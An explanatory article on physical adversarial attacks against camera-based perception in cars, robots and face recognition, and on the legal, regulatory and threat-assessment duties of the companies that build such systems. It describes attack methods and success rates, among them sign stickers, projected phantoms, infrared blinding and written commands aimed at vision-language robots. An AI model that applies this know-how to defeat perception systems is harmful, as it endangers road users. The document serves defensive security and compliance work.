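# Physical attacks on machine vision: the security duties of the companies that build it

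## How physical attacks on machine vision work

A physical attack on machine vision causes a perception system to make mistakes by deliberately changing a scene, its lighting or a sensor's view, without breaking into the system's software. The perception system consists of the lens, sensor, image processing, recognition model, tracking, and the software that acts on the result. Cars with driver assistance, drones, robots and face-recognition cameras all rely on such systems. Stickers on road signs are the best-known kind of attack, but researchers have also used posters, projectors, lasers, mirrors and sound.

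The attacker needs no password and may never touch the product, because the camera captures whatever the attacker puts in the street along with everything else. A company can therefore lock down its software completely and still be vulnerable to these attacks.

### From the stop sign to the brakes

As a car approaches a stop sign, its camera records any light that the scene emits or reflects towards it. An attacker can alter that light in many ways before it reaches the car, such as by putting a sticker on the sign, placing a printed cover over it, or projecting an image onto it. *SoK* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024), a review of 42 security papers on vehicle cameras, traces the image from the scene into the car.

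Some attacks target the camera's lens. A bright light at the right angle produces flare, stray reflections inside the glass that show up as shapes in the image. Sound can disturb some lenses that move to focus. An attacker who can reach the camera can more simply put a sticker of dots on the lens. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) explored this attack, which leaves the objects in view untouched.

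A camera's sensor is a grid of light-sensitive elements behind the lens, covered by a colour filter. Many of these sensors read the image out line by line (a "rolling shutter"), so a lamp that flickers very fast leaves stripes across the picture. Some sensors respond to infrared light that people cannot see, and a strong enough beam saturates them. Software then measures each picture and adjusts the exposure for the next one, so a bright lamp beside a sign can make the camera darken the whole frame, including the sign.

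The image signal processor then turns the raw readings into a colour picture. It fills in missing colours, removes noise, adjusts tones and often shrinks the image. Researchers have hidden content in large images that becomes visible only after they are shrunk, but Kühr and colleagues found little security research on this stage compared with the other stages. The processing mostly hinders attackers who use stickers, because noise removal and compression can erase a fine pattern.

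Next, the recognition model locates the sign and assigns it a label and a confidence score. A tracker links the labels from successive frames into one persistent object, and a planner decides whether to brake. A physical attacker can affect these stages only through the output of earlier ones, but can still tailor the pattern to the model and try to sustain the error long enough for the tracker to register it.

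### Why a small change can flip the answer

*Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) defines an adversarial example as an input that someone has modified very slightly to make a model misclassify it. The paper cites a 2014 finding by Szegedy and colleagues that models misclassify such inputs far more often than inputs with random noise, even when the noise is much larger.

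The explanation is mostly arithmetic. Let J be the loss, a number that measures how badly the model's output fits the correct label, and let x be the picture, a long list of pixel values. For a small change to the picture, the change in J is roughly the sum, over all pixels, of each pixel's change times the model's sensitivity to that pixel. Someone who knows the sensitivities (the gradient, written ∇J) can move every pixel by the same small amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, derive this as the simplest gradient attack:

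x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x))

An attacker chooses the change to each pixel so that all the changes push the model's loss in the same direction, and their tiny effects add up. With random noise, some pixels raise the loss, others lower it, and most of the effect cancels. If a picture has n pixel values and the model is about equally sensitive to each, the chosen change moves the loss by an amount proportional to n, while noise of the same strength typically moves it by an amount proportional to √n. For 250,000 pixel values, the two effects differ by a factor of 500. Real models are not linear and their sensitivities are uneven, so the figure is only an illustration, but it shows why stronger random noise is a poor substitute for a chosen change.

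### Four routes, and two aims

An attacker can change the object, change the light on it, or interfere with the sensor. Hu and colleagues changed the object by pasting a printed patch on the bonnet of a car, and the detector YOLOv3 no longer found the car, according to *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026). An attacker can change the light with a projector, a laser or something much cheaper. In an experiment by Hsiao and colleagues, also described there, sunlight from a round mirror made a model classify a 30 km/h sign as 80 km/h. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a review of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, describes how sound can disturb a camera's stabilisation, so that the images blur and detection fails.

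The remaining method is to place text where the model will read it. This matters for products built on a vision-language model, which takes in images and text together, because a robot could treat a written instruction on a poster as a command. The attacker doesn't have to compute a pixel pattern, and passers-by can read the instruction.

These attacks usually aim to hide an object or make one appear. A hiding attack makes the system miss an object that is there, as with the patch on the bonnet, and could lead to a collision. An appearing attack makes the system report an object that is not there, and could lead to sudden braking. Gupta and Passerone describe printed posters, styled to blend into the road surface, that caused camera-based detectors to report obstacles on an empty road. An attack that makes the model label a stop sign as a speed limit does both, because the planner misses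 the real sign and receives a false one.

### What the attacker has to know

The gradient formula requires access to the model's internals. Security researchers call an attack with this access a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker can learn only from the model's outputs, which may be confidence scores or just a final label. An attacker without access to the internals can use a transfer attack, which means preparing the pattern on their own model and then using it on the unknown one. This often works because an input that fools one model tends to fool others trained for the same task. Kurakin and colleagues showed their printed images to a phone app that ran a different model, and the app mislabelled them too.

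The word "often" is an important qualifier in that sentence, and a demonstration with several pictures doesn't establish a rate. Zhang and colleagues note that many of the studies they reviewed assume white-box access, and that black-box versions are usually weaker. Makers should not take much comfort from this, because an attacker may be able to reverse engineer an approximate copy of a product's model. Some attacks require no information about the model, including several rated by Kühr and colleagues that blind the camera with strong light.

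### Surviving outside the laboratory

Before 2016 the attacks in this literature mostly assumed that the attacker could feed an image file straight into the model. Kurakin and colleagues asked what happens when a camera stands in between. They printed altered and unaltered pictures on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone in normal indoor light, and ran the photographs through Inception v3, a standard image classifier. Each test used 102 randomly chosen pictures. These are the results for changes of up to 16 steps on the 0–255 pixel scale:

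| How they computed the change | Correct, altered file | Correct, photo of altered print | Correct, photo of unaltered print |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% |
| Repeated small steps | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% |
| Repeated steps towards the least likely label | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% |

The model also got a fifth or more of the unaltered prints wrong, as the last column shows. Most of these errors came from the model itself, which had already misclassified 15 to 21% of the unaltered files. Printing and photographing added between 5 and 9 percentage points. Compared with that baseline, the crude one-step change still caused many more errors. The most refined method, almost perfect on the computer, lost most of its effect on paper, and with changes of only 4 steps the gap to the unaltered prints shrank to one percentage point. Fine patterns depend on exact pixel values, which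 the printer and the phone do not preserve. In separate tests, blur, noise and JPEG compression undid up to 80–90% of the refined attacks, while changes in brightness and contrast undid far fewer.

A road sign is harder to attack than these flat pages, which were photographed roughly head-on. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), which appeared at the CVPR computer vision conference in 2018, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues describe the conditions in which a pattern on a sign has to work. The distance and angle change continuously as the car approaches, light and weather vary, and the lens may be dirty. The printer cannot reproduce every colour, the camera cannot resolve very faint marks, and the attacker cannot control the background. To deal with these conditions, they optimised a single pattern over many photographs of signs at different distances,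 angles and light levels, confined it to sticker-shaped patches, and penalised colours that do not print well.

Researchers put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and their classifier labeled it "Speed Limit 45" in all 15 stationary positions, from 5 to 40 feet and at angles up to 60 degrees. Some of the margins were narrow (37% confidence against 31% for "Stop" at one position). The researchers then filmed the sign from a car moving at up to 20 mph, starting about 250 feet away, and tested every tenth frame. The attack succeeded in 84.8% of them.

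The conditions favoured the attacker, though, because Eykholt and colleagues had built the classifier themselves, knew its internals, and cropped the sign out of each frame by hand. When they cropped less carefully, the model gave the attacker's chosen label less often, about 70% of the time. A detector also has to find the sign in the whole image, which a classifier of this kind does not. Lu and colleagues made this point in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), but Eykholt's team soon reported an improved attack that worked on YOLO, a widely used detector. The field has since moved from visible stickers to less noticeable attacks. Gupta and Passerone describe patches that act only in a car's headlights at night, and LED light that produces stripes the camera records but the human eye does not see.

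### When an error reaches the vehicle's behaviour

A vision system can mislabel an object in most frames without changing how the vehicle moves. Zhang and colleagues examined 121 papers on cars, ground robots and drones and drew graphs showing which error leads to which, and under what condition, until the error either dies out or changes the vehicle's movement. The graphs are based on expert judgement rather than measurement. Two specialists drew each one separately and then reconciled their versions. Fifteen researchers checked graphs of papers they knew well and largely approved, but were least satisfied with the treatment of uncertainty. The review excludes cars in which a single network turns images into driving commands, and systems built on large general-purpose models, so it is little help with text attacks on vision-language models.

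In the conventional chain, many errors are stopped when the car combines data from its sensors. If an attack removes an obstacle from the camera's output, a lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) may still detect it. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation in the review, researchers had tested only 4 against combined sensing. The success rates of the other 55 are therefore weak evidence of how well those attacks would work on a car that combines sensors.

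Tracking tends to filter out brief errors. Trackers tolerate a few missed frames, and filters give less weight to a measurement that disagrees with previous ones, so a hiding attack has to keep working frame after frame. A phantom obstacle also has to persist before the planner treats it as real. Ordinary design choices can weaken attacks even when they aren't intended as defences. Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, smooths the paths of other road users and may not predict the movement of slow objects, which makes it harder for an attack to work by causing a false prediction for a parked car.

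But tracking can also help the attacker. If an attack succeeds in most frames, the tracker may carry the error through the rest, making an intermittent error continuous. In a proof of concept on recorded driving data, Zhang and colleagues switched the label of a nearby car to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker dropped the car's history and started a new track, so the software briefly had no prediction of where the car was going.

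An attack can cause hard braking or a collision only if the vision system makes an error close to the vehicle. Close objects are harder to fake or erase because they fill more of the image and show more detail. An attacker can sometimes avoid the need for a close object by using a moving phantom, if the software predicts that its path will cross the car's.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that misreading a stop sign leads to a traffic violation only in certain situations and only if the car has no map data to fall back on. A car can still stop if its map records the stop line. Otherwise it may drive through, and whether anyone gets hurt depends on who else is at the junction.

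## What laws, regulations and standards require

Some rules relevant to physical attacks are binding law, and a company that breaks them can lose the right to sell its product. Others are voluntary technical standards, but approval bodies and courts use them to judge whether a company did its work properly. Government guidance has the least force, although a claimant's lawyer can still cite it in court.

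Most of the binding law deals with cybersecurity in general, and most of the threats it lists involve networks, software and stolen keys. Whether it covers a sticker on a road sign is often a matter of interpretation.

### Vehicle cybersecurity: UN Regulations 155 and 156

The main binding text for vehicles is *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), written by the vehicle forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). Countries that apply it may approve a new type of car, van, lorry, bus, trailer or motorcycle only if the maker meets the regulation. According to *UN R155 compliance*, a guide from the vehicle-security company VicOne, the regulation has applied to all new vehicles in the EU since 7 July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since 1 June 2026. The United States does not apply it.

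The duties fall on the vehicle manufacturer. It must run a certified cybersecurity management system that covers development, production and the years until the last vehicle of the type is off the road. For each vehicle type, it must also carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment, protect the vehicle against the risks it finds, and test the protections before approval. The authority must refuse approval if the assessment omits any threat listed in Annex 5.

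Entry 32.1 is the closest to a camera attack. It includes "manipulation of the information collected by a sensor" and gives the example of a magnet that disturbs a sensor on the gearbox. The plain meaning of those words also covers a sticker that makes a camera report the wrong sign. A maker could argue for a narrower reading, because the entry's other examples involve someone adding or swapping electronics in the vehicle, the regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components", and a road sign is not a component of the car. The narrower reading would make little difference, since the risk assessment must also cover "any other relevant risk", and researchers have been publishing attacks on road signs since 2017.

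The annex is less helpful on what to do about the threat. It gives mitigations for these entries, and most of them do not suit a camera:

| Annex 5 entry | Mitigation in the annex | Value against a sticker or projector |
|---|---|---|
| 32.1, physical manipulation, including of sensor information | Prevent and detect unauthorised access | Little, because the attacker accesses nothing |
| 16.3, interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors | Security controls on systems with remote access | Little, for the same reason |
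| 4.1, spoofed messages | Verify that messages are authentic and intact | None for an ordinary sign, which carries no digital signature |
| 20.3, tampering with monitoring systems | Access control, and possibly comparing data from different sources | Some, if the car has a map or other sensors to compare with |

The mitigation table for entry 32.1 lists only added hardware and omits the sensor example. If a listed mitigation is irrelevant or insufficient, the maker must still find another appropriate one, so the maker chooses its own defence against a sign attack. In January 2023 SAE International, an engineering standards body, warned the UN working party that one interpretation of the spoofing entries could restrict vehicle design, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2023), a page on a site that tracks vehicle rules.

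The regulation requires the maker to do "appropriate and sufficient testing" but does not define "appropriate" or "sufficient". The approval authority then tests a sample of the maker's measures on a vehicle, concentrating on risks that the maker rated high. If sign attacks were rated a low risk, the authority may therefore never test the maker's measures against them. Authorities must also tell each other, through a database called DETA, the minimum performance levels they use for the main requirements. An authority could include a pass mark for camera attacks among these levels, but the regulation itself sets none.

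UN Regulation 156, the companion to Regulation 155, covers software updates. A maker will often fix a weak recognition model by retraining it and sending the new version to cars already on the road. Regulation 156 requires the maker to have a certified system for managing updates, protect them from tampering, and check whether an update affects anything the authority approved. Regulation 155 requires the maker to notify the authority of any change that affects the vehicle's cybersecurity performance. Neither regulation contains a method for checking that the retrained model resists the attack.

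### Assisted and automated driving

UN Regulation 171 covers systems that steer and control speed while a driver supervises. In the regulation's introduction, UNECE states that the driver remains responsible for control and that the system may fail to recognise certain environmental conditions. Some requirements are absolute ("the system shall"), while others only require the system to aim for a result. This allows for limits in perception but does not exempt the maker from the risk assessment under Regulation 155.

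On 24 June 2026 the UN forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs lists it as number 185. Under the UN agreement, countries have six months after notification to object to a new regulation, so this one could not yet be binding in October 2026.

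Regulation 185 depends on a safety case. The law firm Sidley's briefing *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes this as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. The briefing concerns a parallel text, written so that countries outside the UN approval system, such as the United States, can use it too. Like Regulation 185, that text sets no single performance threshold. According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum in March that both texts rely more on the maker's safety management, the safety case and monitoring on the road than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. GlobalAutoRegs also notes that the working party was still discussing a guidance document for the new rules in September.

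An assessor can reject a safety case that ignores well-known attacks on signs, even if no one has written a test for them, but an assessor who knows little about such attacks might accept the same safety case.

### China's GB 44495

China's GB 44495-2024 is a mandatory national standard and has the force of law. It has applied to new vehicle types since 1 January 2026, and from January 2028 it will also apply to types already approved. Like Regulation 155, it requires the maker to run a management system and assess the risks to each vehicle type. It goes further by setting technical requirements and test procedures for external connections, communications, software updates and data.

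Someone who attacks a camera with a sticker uses none of these routes, so the risk assessment is the part of GB 44495 most likely to cover such an attack. The detailed test procedures do not help much. China also plans its own rules on automated driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs, its representative told the UN working party in January 2026 that these rules build on the UN draft and add more detailed provisions.

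### Other products: the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU AI Act is the only one of these binding texts that names adversarial examples among the attacks a company must deal with. Article 15 covers high-risk AI systems and mainly binds the provider, the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name. Providers must make the system resilient against outsiders who try to alter its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, their technical measures must deal with "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". The official wording is on the European Commission's *Article 15* page.

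That phrase is not limited to image files. A printed patch is such an input, and on a natural reading so is a poster with a written command for a vision-language model. A beam that only blinds the camera is a less clear case, because it removes information instead of tricking the model, but it could still count as an attempt to alter the system's performance.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires cybersecurity measures to be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks" but provides no way to measure this. It only instructs the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Nolte and colleagues, in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), identify shortcomings in these provisions and try to connect their legal terms with those used by machine-learning researchers.

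Article 15 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it. That law has been in force since 27 July, according to the National Law Review. Leaseurope, a trade body for the leasing industry, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The stand-alone group includes systems that pick out faces in a crowd but not face unlock on a phone, because the list of high-risk uses excludes systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be.

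Under the EU AI Act, a camera built into a product is high-risk only if it is a safety component and the product needs an outside conformity assessment. A robot camera meant to prevent collisions with people would meet the first condition. By August 2027, the European Commission must specify where existing product law already gives equal protection, and in those cases Article 15 of the Act may apply only in part. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows this change in the text of the Act.

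Article 15 does not apply directly to vehicles and other products in Section B of the AI Act's first annex. According to the recitals to the Omnibus, the laws for those sectors will "in due course" include requirements that correspond to Articles 8 to 15. So a car maker has no direct duty under the AI Act to defend a driver-assistance camera against adversarial examples, while the provider of a crowd-scanning face-recognition system will have one from December 2027.

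The EU Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software that connects to another device or a network, such as a security camera or a household robot. Its design duties apply from 11 December 2027. Makers must assess a product's cybersecurity risks, including those from the environment where people use it, and design it for a level of security that suits those risks. They may not sell it with known exploitable vulnerabilities. The Act excludes medical devices, certified aviation products, and vehicles under EU type approval, including the systems and components built for those vehicles.

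The Cyber Resilience Act's design duties cover matters such as access control, data integrity and the attack surface. They don't mention sensors or adversarial examples, so a maker could read them as applying only to networks. The maker of a high-risk AI system might be tempted to do so, because a product that meets the Act's requirements also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, so far as its declaration of conformity covers them. Under Recital 77 of the AI Act, however, the risk assessment for such a product should consider adversarial attacks. A recital guides interpretation and doesn't create a duty by itself, but a maker that ignored these attacks would have a hard time defending its declaration.

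### Standards and guidance

Regulation 155 does not require anyone to follow a particular standard. In a footnote, UNECE names ISO/SAE 21434 (on cybersecurity engineering), ISO 26262 (on faults in electronics) and the early version of ISO 21448 (on hazards when nothing is broken) as examples of standards an authority's assessors should know. An assessor who knows ISO/SAE 21434 will expect to see the documents it calls for, and a maker that took a different approach will have to explain why.

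ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is the vehicle industry's document on AI and safety. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can issue faster and with less agreement than a full standard. It addresses unsafe vehicle behavior that arises when an AI component's output isn't good enough, when someone makes a mistake in development, or when hardware fails at random. A team that follows it should learn a good deal about when its camera fails, but the analysis of deliberate attacks belongs mainly to ISO/SAE 21434. A company that gives one document to its safety team and the other to its security team can easily end up with nobody responsible for physical attacks on the camera's vision, such as stickers placed to mislead it.

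The most explicit US federal text on camera attacks, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles* (2022), is voluntary guidance. In a section on sensors, the agency recommends that manufacturers consider "road sign modification", camera blinding and the "excitation of machine learning false positives" (roughly, appearing attacks). The footnotes cite practical demonstrations, including one by McAfee Labs on road signs and one by Tencent's Keen Security Lab on Tesla's Autopilot. The agency also recommends that companies put the safety of occupants and other road users first when they assess risks, and that they give suppliers clear expectations. Its broader aim is for vehicles to behave safely even when an attack succeeds.

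The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has binding powers under the federal law that requires manufacturers to recall vehicles with a safety defect. In 2015, Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles after two researchers took remote control of a Jeep. That attack exploited the car's software, and it is unclear how the agency would treat a camera that a sticker can fool. But a manufacturer could hardly claim that the risk was unknown, since the agency itself had published information about it.

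### Liability in Europe

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but doesn't have to prove negligence. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements when they decide whether a product is defective, so claimants can cite the loosely worded duties of Regulation 155 as evidence in a civil case.

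Under the directive, if a defect and a third party's act together cause damage, the third party's role does not reduce the maker's liability to the injured person. The 1985 directive had the same rule, and the new directive's recitals expressly apply it to attackers who exploit a cybersecurity vulnerability.

A court would still have to decide whether the product was defective. No camera reads every altered sign correctly, and a buyer is not entitled to expect one that does. The court would probably consider whether similar cars read the sign correctly with the same sticker on it, whether an inexpensive check against the map would have caught the error, and what the maker had told drivers.

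The maker's own records could determine whether a claim succeeds. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the maker to disclose evidence, which could include its risk assessment and test results. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the product is defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. The requirements contain no pass mark, so a claimant would struggle to prove a breach from a poor test result, but would find it much easier to attack a risk assessment that never mentions road signs.

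Makers can also plead that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. The defence looks weak for stickers on signs and stronger for a technique that researchers first publish after the sale. Even then, a maker is in a worse position if it still controls the car's software and could have sent an update.

### "Reasonable security" in the United States

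No general federal statute sets security duties for products with cameras. The Federal Trade Commission instead relies on its power to act against unfair and deceptive practices. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. The Commission has long treated poor data security as unfair, and lawyers summarise the resulting duty as "reasonable security". California uses the phrase in a statute that requires connected devices to have features that protect the device and its information from unauthorised access, destruction, use, modification or disclosure.

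The main US federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, is hard to apply to a sticker on a road sign, because the attacker never touches the car's computer or its data. *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (Calo, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) examines whether the law should treat such an attack as hacking. The statute punishes people who enter a computer without authorisation, and people who knowingly transmit "information" or a "command" and so intentionally damage a computer. It defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of a system or its data. A prosecutor could argue that a doctored sign transmits information to the car and impairs its integrity, but a defence lawyer could reply that the car's computer worked exactly as its makers built it.

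Calo and colleagues saw risks whether or not the law treats tricking a model as hacking. If it does not, some harmful conduct may go unpunished, and companies have less reason to defend against it because their security duties developed around break-ins. If it does, the law may deter the researchers who find these weaknesses. A broad reading could also cover a protester who wears make-up to defeat face recognition.

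Under ordinary injury law in many US states, a claimant can show a design defect by pointing to a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced a foreseeable risk. A stranger's criminal act can relieve the maker of liability, but generally not when that act is the danger the maker should have guarded against. Many states, unlike the EU's product liability directive, let a jury assign part of the blame to the attacker, which can reduce what the maker pays.

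### One sticker, four parties

Suppose a stranger puts tape on a 30 km/h sign in an EU country, and the camera in a new car reads it as 80. The car speeds up, the driver reacts late, and the car hits a cyclist. McAfee researchers produced a similar misreading in a 2020 demonstration that NHTSA cites. They put a short strip of tape on a 35 mph sign, and a 2016 Tesla with a Mobileye camera read it as 85 and began to accelerate.

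The driver's insurer will normally compensate the cyclist first and then look for someone to share the cost. The driver had to supervise the car and may well be at fault, but the maker could still be liable.

**The car maker** answers to the approval authority for its risk assessment, choice of defences and testing. It is liable to the cyclist if the car was defective, and it cannot reduce what it owes by the stranger's share of the blame. If the car's map showed a limit of 30, the maker's hardest task will be to explain why the car accelerated to 80 on a single camera reading. It cannot pass responsibility for this to the camera supplier, because the decision to act on the reading is part of the whole vehicle's design.

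**The camera supplier** has no direct duty under Regulation 155, which requires the maker to manage supplier risks. Its security duties come mostly from its contract with the maker. Under the Product Liability Directive, however, the cyclist can also sue the supplier if the camera was defective and made the car defective. Each company would then be liable for the full amount, and they could settle the shares between themselves. The supplier has a defence if the fault lay in the car's design or in the maker's instructions to the supplier. A written statement of the camera's performance limits, and a record that the maker received it, would help prove that defence.

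**The road authority** is responsible for the sign, not the car. On major roads, EU law requires member states to consider whether both human drivers and driver-assistance systems can read signs and markings. Whether the authority must pay compensation depends on national law, and usually on whether it knew or should have known about the damage and had time to repair it. It rarely has that time if someone put tape on the sign the night before. An attack that people are less likely to notice may also stay in place longer without anyone being at fault for leaving it there.

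**The attacker** is liable for the injury and has probably committed a crime, whether or not the attack legally counts as hacking. Germany criminalises dangerous interference with road traffic. In England and Wales, it is an offence to interfere with a traffic sign where the danger would be obvious to a reasonable person. These laws fit such attacks better than computer-crime statutes because they address the danger on the road rather than how the car processes an image. But the police may never identify the attacker, and few individuals can pay for a serious injury, so the insurer and the companies will often bear the cost.

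### No test condition and no pass mark

None of these texts sets test conditions or a pass mark for physical attacks on cameras, such as how bright the light should be, the distance or angle to test from, the number of trials, or the highest acceptable attack success rate. Regulation 155 leaves performance levels to the approval authorities. GB 44495 has test procedures, but for other kinds of attack. Article 15 of the AI Act requires providers to declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use, but a figure measured on unaltered signs would not show a buyer how accurately the system reads altered ones.

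Regulators already write detailed test conditions into rules. UN Regulation No. 152, on automatic emergency braking, sets vehicle speeds, targets and a minimum level of daylight in lux for its test runs. Attacks are harder to specify, because makers soon train their models to recognise a published test pattern, while attackers choose another. This is a good reason not to write one sticker into law, but a regulator could still require makers to report the light, distance, number of trials and success rate for the attacks they tested. For now, makers choose the test conditions, and an assessor or a judge decides later whether they chose well enough.

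## Deciding which physical attacks the product must withstand

No camera product can resist every physical attack, so its maker has to choose which ones to defend against, and may have to justify the choice years later. In the vehicle industry, this choice belongs in the threat analysis, where the maker lists possible attacks, rates the harm and feasibility of each, and decides how to treat the risk. The cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434 sets out these steps. Published examples mostly deal with networks and control units, but the same steps work for attacks that use a sticker or a projector.

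### From the asset to the treatment

A car's front camera might read speed limits for the cruise control and detect pedestrians for automatic emergency braking. The team first lists the things worth protecting, called assets, and the property of each that an attacker could damage. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) applies the standard to attacks on a vehicle's electronics and recommends stating this property precisely. For the camera, "the integrity of the list of detected pedestrians" is a better entry than "the camera is vulnerable to projectors", because it also covers methods that nobody has tried yet.

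A damage scenario describes the harm to road users. Here, the car brakes hard for a pedestrian who does not exist, and the car behind runs into it. The team rates the harm separately for safety, money, operation and privacy, each as negligible, moderate, major or severe. The ratings depend only on the consequence, so an ingenious attack that causes a small dent still gets a low rating.

The threat scenario explains how the property fails. In this case, someone makes the camera report a pedestrian who is not there. An attack path gives the sequence of events, from the attacker setting up a projector beside the road to the planner applying the brakes. Putting up a board with a printed figure on it would be another path to the same result. The standard suggests rating the feasibility of each path separately and giving the whole scenario the rating of the easiest one.

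The company rates an attack's feasibility from very low to high and combines this with the impact to get a risk value from 1 to 5. It then avoids, reduces, shares or retains the risk. If it retains a risk because of an assumption, such as "no one has shown this on our camera", it has to write down its reasoning as a cybersecurity claim, which it can later monitor.

### Three attacks, scored

The standard lets each company choose how to rate feasibility. The most detailed of its three example methods adds up points for five factors, and more points mean a harder attack. Breier and Hou reproduce the values:

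| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to 1 day 0, 1 week 1, 1 month 4, 6 months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke items 9 |

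A total of 0–13 means high feasibility, 14–19 medium, 20–24 low, and 25 or more very low. Even an attack that takes an expert many days can fall in the high band. *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (2020) gives an example in which an expert spends 14 days on an attack, using standard equipment and public information, and rates its feasibility as high. The attack would total 10 on the points above.

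The next table applies these points to three attacks: a printed cover that makes the camera read a 30 km/h sign as 80, a roadside projector that shows a pedestrian, and an infrared source that hides a real pedestrian from the camera. The "inventor" has to develop the method, the "follower" has a published method that works on this type of camera, and the "buyer" has a ready-made kit. The scores are illustrative and do not come from a published assessment, and another team could justify different ones.

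| Attack | Attacker | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Opportunity | Equipment | Total | Feasibility | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed sign | Inventor | 17 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 24 | Low | 3 |
| Printed sign | Follower | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 | High | 5 |
| Printed sign | Buyer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | High | 5 |
| Projector | Inventor | 4 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 15 | Medium | 3 |
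| Projector | Follower | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 12 | High | 4 |
| Projector | Buyer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 | High | 4 |
| Infrared source | Inventor | 17 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 31 | Very low | 2 |
| Infrared source | Follower | 1 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 15 | Medium | 4 |
| Infrared source | Buyer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 | High | 5 |

The risk values assume a severe impact for the sign and the infrared source, which could each lead to a death, and a major impact for the projector. In the standard's example matrix, a severe impact gives risks of 2, 3, 4 and 5 as feasibility rises from very low to high, and a major impact gives 1, 2, 3 and 4. A moderate impact reaches a risk of 3 only when feasibility is high, according to *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025).

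Knowledge scores 0 for all three attacks because an attacker can buy or rent the same car and experiment on it, or prepare a transfer attack on another model. Opportunity is easy for the sign, which stands unguarded on a public road. The projector and the infrared source score 4 for opportunity because each needs a suitable place, a power supply and a car arriving at the right moment. The projector attack takes less time to devise than the other two because a picture of a person already looks like a person, so the attacker doesn't have to compute a pattern.

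The infrared score depends heavily on the hardware. If the lens has a filter that blocks infrared light well, the attack may not work at all. A team that doesn't know what filter its supplier fitted can't score this attack.

### What publication does to a rating

The infrared attack's rating rises from very low to high even though the car hasn't changed. Breier and Hou found the same effect in attacks on electronics, where the first attacker may need months but later ones need only the published procedure and the equipment. Much of the jump comes from how the table scores elapsed time, with 4 points for up to one month and 17 for up to six months.

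One recommendation is to base the rating by default on an attacker who repeats a method someone else found, since cars can stay on the road for well over a decade and methods leak out in that time. Smart card evaluators already rate finding an attack and repeating it separately, but ISO/SAE 21434 does not make the distinction. The argument seems at least as strong for cameras, because an owner can't replace the road signs and a maker may not be able to retrain the model before someone posts a working pattern online.

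However, publishing an attack does not immediately lead others to copy it. Hamon and Junklewitz tested this at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in 2023, in *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks*. To rebuild GRAPHITE, a published white-box method for designing patches for road signs, they had to fix faults in the public code and track down settings that the GRAPHITE paper left out. In simulation, their patches worked under 75% of the changes in viewpoint and light that the method had optimised for, close to the 78% from the original code. Under a different set of changes, the figure fell to 55%.

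Hamon and Junklewitz then printed patches on ordinary paper and fixed them to a real stop sign in a laboratory. A small change in the camera's angle could decide whether the attack worked. They had expertise in both AI and security but limited time, and they never achieved a stable process. They concluded that this should lower the threat rating. Their result supports a high time score for the inventor and shows why the follower's row should wait until someone has reproduced a method on a comparable camera. The result is less relevant to projectors, which need no finely computed pattern, and it involved only one attack framework three years ago.

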